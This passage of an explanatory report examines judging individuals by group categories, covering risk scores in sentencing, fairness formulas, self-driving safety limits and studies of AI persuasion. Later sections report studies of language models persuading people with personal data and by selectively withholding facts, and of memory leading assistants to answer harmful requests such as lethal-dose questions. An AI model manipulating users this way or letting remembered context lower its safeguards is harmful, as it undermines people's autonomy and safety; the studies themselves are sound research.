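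The logician John Venn described this problem, now called the *reference class problem*, in the nineteenth century. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that it affects nearly every account of what probability is, including those that do not define it by counting cases. He proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, there is a probability that the woman reoffends *given* that she is 19, and another *given* that she is a woman, but there need not be a single unconditional probability that she reoffends.

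On this view, "what is her real risk?" is an incomplete question, and a court that receives a score should ask what it is conditional on. Loomis's expert made a similar complaint, testifying that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The risk also depends on what counts as reoffending. In the Broward County data that Lin and colleagues used, 48% of defendants were arrested again for any offense, and 11% were arrested again for violence.

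Hájek's proposal clarifies the problem but does not remove it, because the judge still has to choose a sentence. It does undermine the idea that a perfectly individual probability exists and that risk scores fail to capture it. Safety margins for robots have a similar limit, since the mathematics allows useful guarantees for chosen groups but not for every individual.

### Complaints that remain

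If every prediction must rely on groups, a defendant needs a more specific complaint than "you judged me by my group". Three remain, and each would require a different remedy.

One complaint is that the court ignored relevant evidence. This is the unused-evidence failure from the start of the report, and both Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson would recognise it as a failure to treat someone as an individual. Suppose a man's score is high because of convictions in his twenties, and he has since spent ten years in steady work. If the tool has no input for his work history, a judge can still consider it, provided someone puts it in the file and the judge is willing to depart from the score. The complaint fails if the missing fact would not have changed the prediction.

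Another objection is that the category deserves special protection. Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that this made the scores more accurate. The Broward County data support the court on that point, since 38% of women and 51% of men reoffended. Predicting the overall rate of 48% for everyone would overstate the women's risk by 10 percentage points and understate the men's by about 2. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Wisconsin said that COMPAS only compared men with other men. If so, this may have helped Loomis, because a man with a long record stands out less among men than in a mixed group.

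Accuracy is not always a sufficient defence. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state showed that 2% of men aged 18 to 20 had been arrested for drink-driving, compared with 0.18% of women, but the law also burdened the 98% of young men who had not been arrested. Loomis cited this case but based his challenge on due process rather than equal protection, so the Wisconsin court did not decide whether COMPAS would have passed the same test.

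Race is harder to deal with, because a tool can produce racial differences without using race. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants in Broward County as high-risk than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Holsinger and colleagues point out that if a score is equally reliable for two groups with different rates of rearrest, the groups must differ in how often the tool makes each kind of mistake.

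| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 900 |
| Rearrested | 450 (50%) | 360 (40%) |
| Flagged as high-risk | 600 | 300 |
| Rearrested among those flagged | 360 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Rearrested among those not flagged | 90 (30%) | 180 (30%) |
| Flagged among those not rearrested | 240 of 450 (53%) | 120 of 540 (22%) |

A flag means a 60% chance of rearrest in both groups. Yet people in Group A who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to have been flagged as their counterparts in Group B. They bear the consequences of what others in their group do, which is close to what people object to in group judgement. Better statistics would remove the difference only if they distinguished more of the people who will be rearrested from those who won't.

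The rates may also be misleading, because rearrest depends on where the police look as well as on what people do. Dressel and Farid noted that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. A tool that predicts arrests accurately can therefore still give a distorted picture of crime.

The last complaint is that the person can't change or contest the score. Most of the inputs to COMPAS, such as age at first arrest, are fixed, so a defendant who stops drinking or finds work may see little change in the score even if their risk has fallen. Holsinger and colleagues argue for tools that measure things people can change, and cite studies of two such tools in which people whose scores fell were less likely to be arrested later. With a score of this kind, a person can see what to work on, and a probation officer has some idea of how to help.

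Loomis could correct a wrong answer on his form, but he couldn't find out how much that answer mattered or argue that it should matter less. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it was enough that he could check the answers and present other evidence. Dressel and Farid's result weakens the case for secrecy. If a formula using only age and number of past convictions is about as accurate as COMPAS, a court could use it and lose very little accuracy, and every defendant could see how it worked. It wouldn't help a defendant who wants a score they can change, because they can't reduce their past convictions or age faster.

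### Treating similar people similarly

Computer scientists have tried to give individuals a form of protection that a program can enforce. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed the best-known version, *individual fairness*, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). Their principle is that a system should treat similar people similarly, which they write as a limit:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

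Here d(x, y) is the distance between people x and y, which is small if they are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the system gives person x each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. For example, if two defendants are 0.1 apart, their chances of release may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

A sharp cutoff breaks this rule. COMPAS labels a score of 7 medium and a score of 8 high. If a court released everyone with a medium score and detained everyone with a high one, two nearly identical people could have a 100% and a 0% chance of release. To follow the rule, the court would have to lower the chance gradually as scores rose, which means deciding some cases by a weighted lottery, and few people would accept a lottery for prison. The rule suits decisions that come in degrees, such as how often someone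 on probation has to report to an officer.

The limit applies to every pair of people, so a system can't satisfy it by treating women well on average while treating one woman much worse than a man who is just like her. But the formula doesn't define how alike two people are. Dwork and colleagues assume that someone supplies the distances between people for each task, and acknowledge that this is the most demanding part of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set the distances, and that the public should be able to see and debate them.

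Whether the 19-year-old woman should be treated like a 45-year-old man with the same charge and the same number of convictions depends on what similarity means. If it means having done the same things, the two are almost identical and should get almost the same treatment. If it means having the same risk of reoffending, they may differ greatly, because her youth raises her estimated risk, although her sex lowers it. If it means being equally to blame, her youth may instead count in her favour.

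More data would not show which of these to use, since none of them is a mistake about the facts. Comparing people by risk also brings back the reference class problem, because the distance between two people's risks depends on the groups used to estimate them. Researchers could ask people which defendants seem alike and fit the distances to their answers, but the answers may contain prejudices that the rule is supposed to guard against. The rule also doesn't limit how harsh the treatment is, so a court that imprisoned everyone would satisfy it.

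The dispute over using Loomis's sex in his risk score also depends on what makes two people similar. If a man and a woman with the same record count as similar, a tool that scores them differently is unfair to one of them. But scoring them the same is unfair to the woman if similarity means equal risk, because her predicted risk is lower. The Wisconsin court put risk first when it accepted accuracy as a justification for using sex, while the US Supreme Court gave more weight to equal treatment when it struck down Oklahoma's beer law.

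## When safety needs a prediction about the individual

A judge choosing a sentence has to decide about one particular defendant. A car approaching a pedestrian often doesn't need a prediction of what that pedestrian wants, because it can keep clear of everywhere a pedestrian could be in the next two seconds. The judge uses categories to make a *best guess* about what an agent will do, while the car uses them to set a *limit* on what an agent could do. For example, "pedestrians usually stay on the pavement" is a best guess, and "pedestrians here move no faster than 5 metres per second" is a limit.

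An assumed limit on an agent's behaviour can hold even when the agent's unusual goals make a best guess wrong. For example, a system may wrongly guess where a man is going if he pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He would probably still stay within a limit of 5 metres per second, and designers could set that limit without having recorded anyone who moves as he does.

### Limits in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

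In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such limits for driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. They first concede that no car can rule out every accident. A car with others on all sides cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying parked.

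The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, which means preparing for the worst that others might *reasonably* do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets numerical limits for this behavior, such as how hard the car in front might brake. A car that follows the RSS rules never causes a collision as long as everyone else stays within those limits, and if all road users followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

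The simplest rule concerns following distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, v, and the front car suddenly brakes. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the rear car accelerates at a rate a during its response time t, then brakes at only b. The front car brakes at no more than B. The gap the rear car needs is

gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − v² / 2B

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, written for a software library that implements RSS, suggests starting values of 1 second for t, and 3.5, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the rear car travels 15.6 metres during its response time and another 37.8 metres while braking, a total of 53.4 metres. The front car stops in 12.1 metres, so the rear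 car needs a gap of 41.4 metres.

The front car may brake harder than the limit. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared. The table shows what happens if the rear car has left exactly 41.4 metres and everything else is the worst case that RSS allows.

| Front car's braking (m/s²) | Gap the rear car needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the assumed limit) | 41.4 m | Stops just in time |
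| 10 | 43.8 m | Hits the front car at 16 km/h |
| 12 | 45.4 m | Hits the front car at 20 km/h |
| Stops instantly, for example against a wall | 53.4 m | Hits the front car at 35 km/h |

Exceeding an assumed limit does not always cause a crash, because the other assumptions leave some safety margin. If the rear car holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, a gap of 30 metres is enough even when the front car brakes at 12 m/s².

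A designer could remove the risk by assuming that the car in front may stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Even 41.4 metres is far more than the 25 metres that Intel gives as common practice in Germany at this speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the limits, because the limits determine what every driver may assume about everyone else.

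### Limits on pedestrians

RSS also sets limits for pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a person standing in a residential street who accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then slows down at the same rate. This person moves 50 centimetres, so a car must be able to stop before it comes that close.

The calculation assumes that the person reacts to the car. Someone who doesn't notice it and keeps walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in two seconds. A blind person, someone absorbed in a phone or a three-year-old may exceed the limit without moving fast.

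Some of the assumptions are about right of way. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, a car with a green light may assume that they will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If they step out too late, the car is not responsible for the collision under RSS. Similarly, a car may assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly run out. These assumptions are best guesses about typical behaviour that RSS uses as limits. They determine who is to blame for a collision, but a child who does run out could still be hit.

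RSS would have helped in Tempe, because Elaine Herzberg was already on the road when the car's sensors detected her. With Intel's starting values, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 92 metres to stop, and she was 107 metres away. A car following RSS would not have needed to guess that she wanted to cross. It would still have needed the right limits on her movement, though, and Uber's software in effect set the maximum speed of "other" objects to zero by assuming that they stayed where they were.

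Under RSS, a car that can't determine which route another vehicle will take must respond safely to all the possibilities. A designer could apply this rule to an object whose label keeps changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and use the limits that allow for the most movement. Intel's library similarly treats every other car as human-driven, because it can't always determine which ones are, and allows for a human's slower response time of 2 seconds.

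### The IEEE standard

The engineering organisation IEEE published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For several common situations, the standard lists what a developer must make assumptions about. When a car passes a pedestrian, for example, the developer must assume limits on how fast the pedestrian might move sideways, how quickly they might accelerate and how long they might take to react.

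The overview gives the limits as symbols, without numbers, and the research it summarises shows why numbers are hard to choose. Pedestrians at one crosswalk averaged 1.5 metres per second. The fastest jaywalker in another study reached 4.6, and the highest running speed in the review was 12.4, about that of a champion sprinter. Someone 5 metres from a car's path would reach it in 3.3 seconds at 1.5 metres per second, 1.1 seconds at 4.6 and 0.4 seconds at 12.4. A car would have to drive very slowly past every occupied pavement if the limit were 12.4, but lowering it to 1.5 would leave out every runner.

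*WG*, the web page of the IEEE group that wrote the standard, lists a 2024 guide to choosing these values and updating them as a situation develops. Evidence about an individual can therefore change a limit as well as a best guess. For example, a car could raise its limit for a pedestrian who starts to run. The page also states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction and that following it does not guarantee safety, so a developer could comply and still apply a parked car's limits to a person.

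### When individual evidence is worth its cost

Limits work well if one action is safe for everybody and does not cost too much. Otherwise, the system has to decide whether to find out more about the agent in front of it. It should seek or wait for individual evidence if

p × H > c

The system should gather more evidence about an agent when pH > c, where p is the chance that the agent is atypical in a way that matters, H is the harm that the evidence would allow the system to avoid, and c is what the system loses by gathering it. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is atypical, treating that agent as typical causes 10,000 units of harm, and slowing down to observe loses 1 unit. Slowing down avoids an expected 10 units of harm for a loss of 1, so the system should slow down. The two sides would be equal if one agent in 10,000 were atypical.

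H includes only the harm that the evidence would prevent, so it is zero if the evidence would not change the system's action. If slowing down reveals an atypical agent soon enough in only one case in 20, the expected benefit falls from 10 units to 0.5, and slowing down is no longer worthwhile.

The same rule also determines when the system should stop observing. Suppose typical agents always look ordinary, and atypical ones look ordinary in only one second out of ten. After one ordinary second, the chance that the agent is atypical drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, and the expected benefit of observing for another second is about equal to the loss from waiting. After two ordinary seconds, the chance is about one in 100,000, and the system should stop observing and proceed.

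If the chance that an agent is atypical is unknown, having met no atypical agents can be misleading. A system that has met 1,000 agents, none of them atypical, can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in 1,000 are atypical. It would need about 30,000 such encounters to be equally confident that the rate is below the break-even point of one in 10,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar argument against judging cars by test mileage. A car that causes an average of one fatal accident per million hours has about a 37% chance of completing its first million hours without one.

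Uncertainty about p often favours looking. If the rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, the average is about one in 2,000, and slowing down still avoids 5 units of expected harm. But the rule fails when a type is missing, because the system treats p as zero and the rule then never favours looking.

**If the harm is irreversible**, comparing average outcomes can leave out too much. Suppose a hospital robot meets 100 people a day at the break-even rate of one serious injury per 10,000 encounters, where the rule treats slowing down and carrying on as equally good. If the robot always carries on, it has a 97% chance of causing at least one serious injury within a year. The hospital can pay for the damage from a spilled tray and adjust the robot, but adjusting it after a death does nothing for the person who died.

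A designer can allow for this by giving irreversible harm extra weight. At a rate of one in 20,000, the ordinary calculation gives a benefit of 0.5 units, and the robot doesn't slow down. If irreversible harm counts three times as much, the benefit is 1.5 units, and the robot slows down. Another option is to cap the chance of irreversible harm, regardless of the expected-value calculation. Both options require a value judgement that more data can't provide.

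**If there is no time to learn**, waiting for evidence has no benefit and the system must act on the category alone. The useful decision is then an earlier one, such as how fast to drive. If a person steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that takes 1 second to respond and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h hits them at about 48 km/h. At 30 km/h, it stops in less than 13 metres. Driving slowly past a school gives the car time to respond to a child it hasn't seen yet, but it makes every trip past the school longer for every passenger.

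### Alternatives to predicting the individual

A system that can't predict an individual well has other ways to keep them safe. It can act safely for every plausible member of the category, as RSS does, though the added caution inconveniences everyone. It can widen its predictions for people who don't behave as its model expects, as the drone did, but then it has somewhat less room to move and must go slower. It can ask or verify, which takes the person's time and works only if the answer is true. It can also hand the decision to someone who knows the person, such as a nurse on the ward, who then has less time for other work.

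The table compares these for 1,000 people, one of whom is atypical. The figures are invented and are based on the assumption that slowing down for a person prevents all harm to them.

| Approach | Cost of the approach | Total cost if the harm is 10,000 | Total cost if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone as typical | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Slow down for everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
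| Slow down for the 50 people who look unusual; misses 10% of atypical people | 50 | 1,050 | 150 |
| Ask everyone; misses 20% | 200 | 2,200 | 400 |
| Call a nurse for everyone; misses 1% | 5,000 | 5,100 | 5,010 |

When the harm is very large, missing even a few people outweighs the delay of slowing down for everyone. When the harm is smaller, slowing down only for people who look unusual is much better. Calling a nurse for everyone is too burdensome in both cases, but it could make sense for a few uncertain ones. The nurse also has to be available and paying attention, and Uber's operator in Tempe wasn't paying attention.

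Acting safely for everyone is harder when people need different things. *Safe for Whom* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) studied health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. Another model, o3, then rated the safety of the same answers, with and without access to the user's profile.

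The answers scored about 5 out of 7, or "safe", when they were rated without a user profile. They scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. A rating for a generic user therefore missed most of the danger to the people most at risk. Kempermann and colleagues did not systematically check o3's ratings against experts' ratings, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

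They also tested whether more information about users would help by adding one, three or five facts to each question. They chose either the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap. Asking a few good questions may therefore not be enough, and a model that asks many will annoy people who only want a quick answer.

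### What individual prediction costs in privacy

Evidence about an individual can be brief. A car needs a pedestrian's positions over the last few seconds, but it doesn't need their name and can delete the positions once the pedestrian is out of range. A hospital robot that remembers who steps aside has to recognise people when it meets them again, perhaps from their faces or badges. Its record also shows where each nurse was and when, which an employer could use for other purposes.

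The cost c in the decision rule should include the loss of privacy from keeping records on individuals. In the earlier example, all 1,000 people would lose some privacy so that the robot could identify one of them, and individual evidence was worth at most 10 units per person. If the privacy loss from a permanent record is 12 units per person, the record is not worth keeping. Slowing down still loses only 1 unit and leaves no record.

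More information about a person can also make a system less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how assistants that remember past conversations can mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one. For example, an assistant that remembers that a user works in a pharmacy might answer a question about lethal doses that it would otherwise refuse. Even an accurate memory may be a poor guide to what the user wants this time.

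### Prediction as a tool for manipulation

A system that can predict what will persuade a particular person can use the prediction against them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 600 short online debates with 900 people (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

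Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81% higher odds of moving closer to their opponent's view than those who debated a person who lacked it. This means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Neither GPT-4 without the information nor people with it were clearly more or less persuasive than people without it.

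It is less certain that the personal information caused the difference. The researchers originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with this information than without it, but they withdrew that claim in a September 2026 *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The estimated increase in odds was 49%, with an uncertainty range from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The information was also a list of type labels. GPT-4 could use them to guess what would appeal to a young, employed Democrat, but it had no record of what had persuaded the particular person before.

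A much larger study found only a small effect from personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Some models received information about the person, including their current opinion and their own explanation of it. Across all the methods tested, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

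Personalisation can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly tailored appeals did better in only one. A persuader who relies on a type label therefore risks losing people a generic message would have persuaded.

### Persuading without understanding the person

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model needs to understand a target's mind to persuade it. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals' effects, and the target is missing four. The target will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns only a certain two of the missing facts, but it will prefer a different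 one if it learns all four. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and values, then reveal the right facts and hold back the others.

In some games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in others the persuader had to ask. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
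| Program that always reasons logically | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program that always reasons logically | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People playing a role with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When the program's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than a persuader that revealed facts at random. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. Moore and colleagues found no evidence that o3 could take another agent's mental states into account when planning, but they acknowledge that it may have struggled with long plans in general, or with a program that gave no information unless asked.

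o3 persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, even when it had to work out what they knew and valued. In the hidden role-playing games, it asked a question in fewer than half of the games on average, but still succeeded in about half. People volunteered information, and many seem to have responded to the sheer number of facts. This didn't necessarily leave them worse off, because in the role-playing games, judged by their assigned values, their choices were never worse than those the program would have made from the same conversation.

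The 94% in the last row comes from only 18 games, and the improvement over 43% was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. The result still suggests that o3 could use a person's values well when it had them, although it was poor at eliciting them with questions. Newer models may be better at this. Withholding personal data from a chatbot could therefore make it less persuasive in some situations, but would not stop it from persuading people it has little information about.
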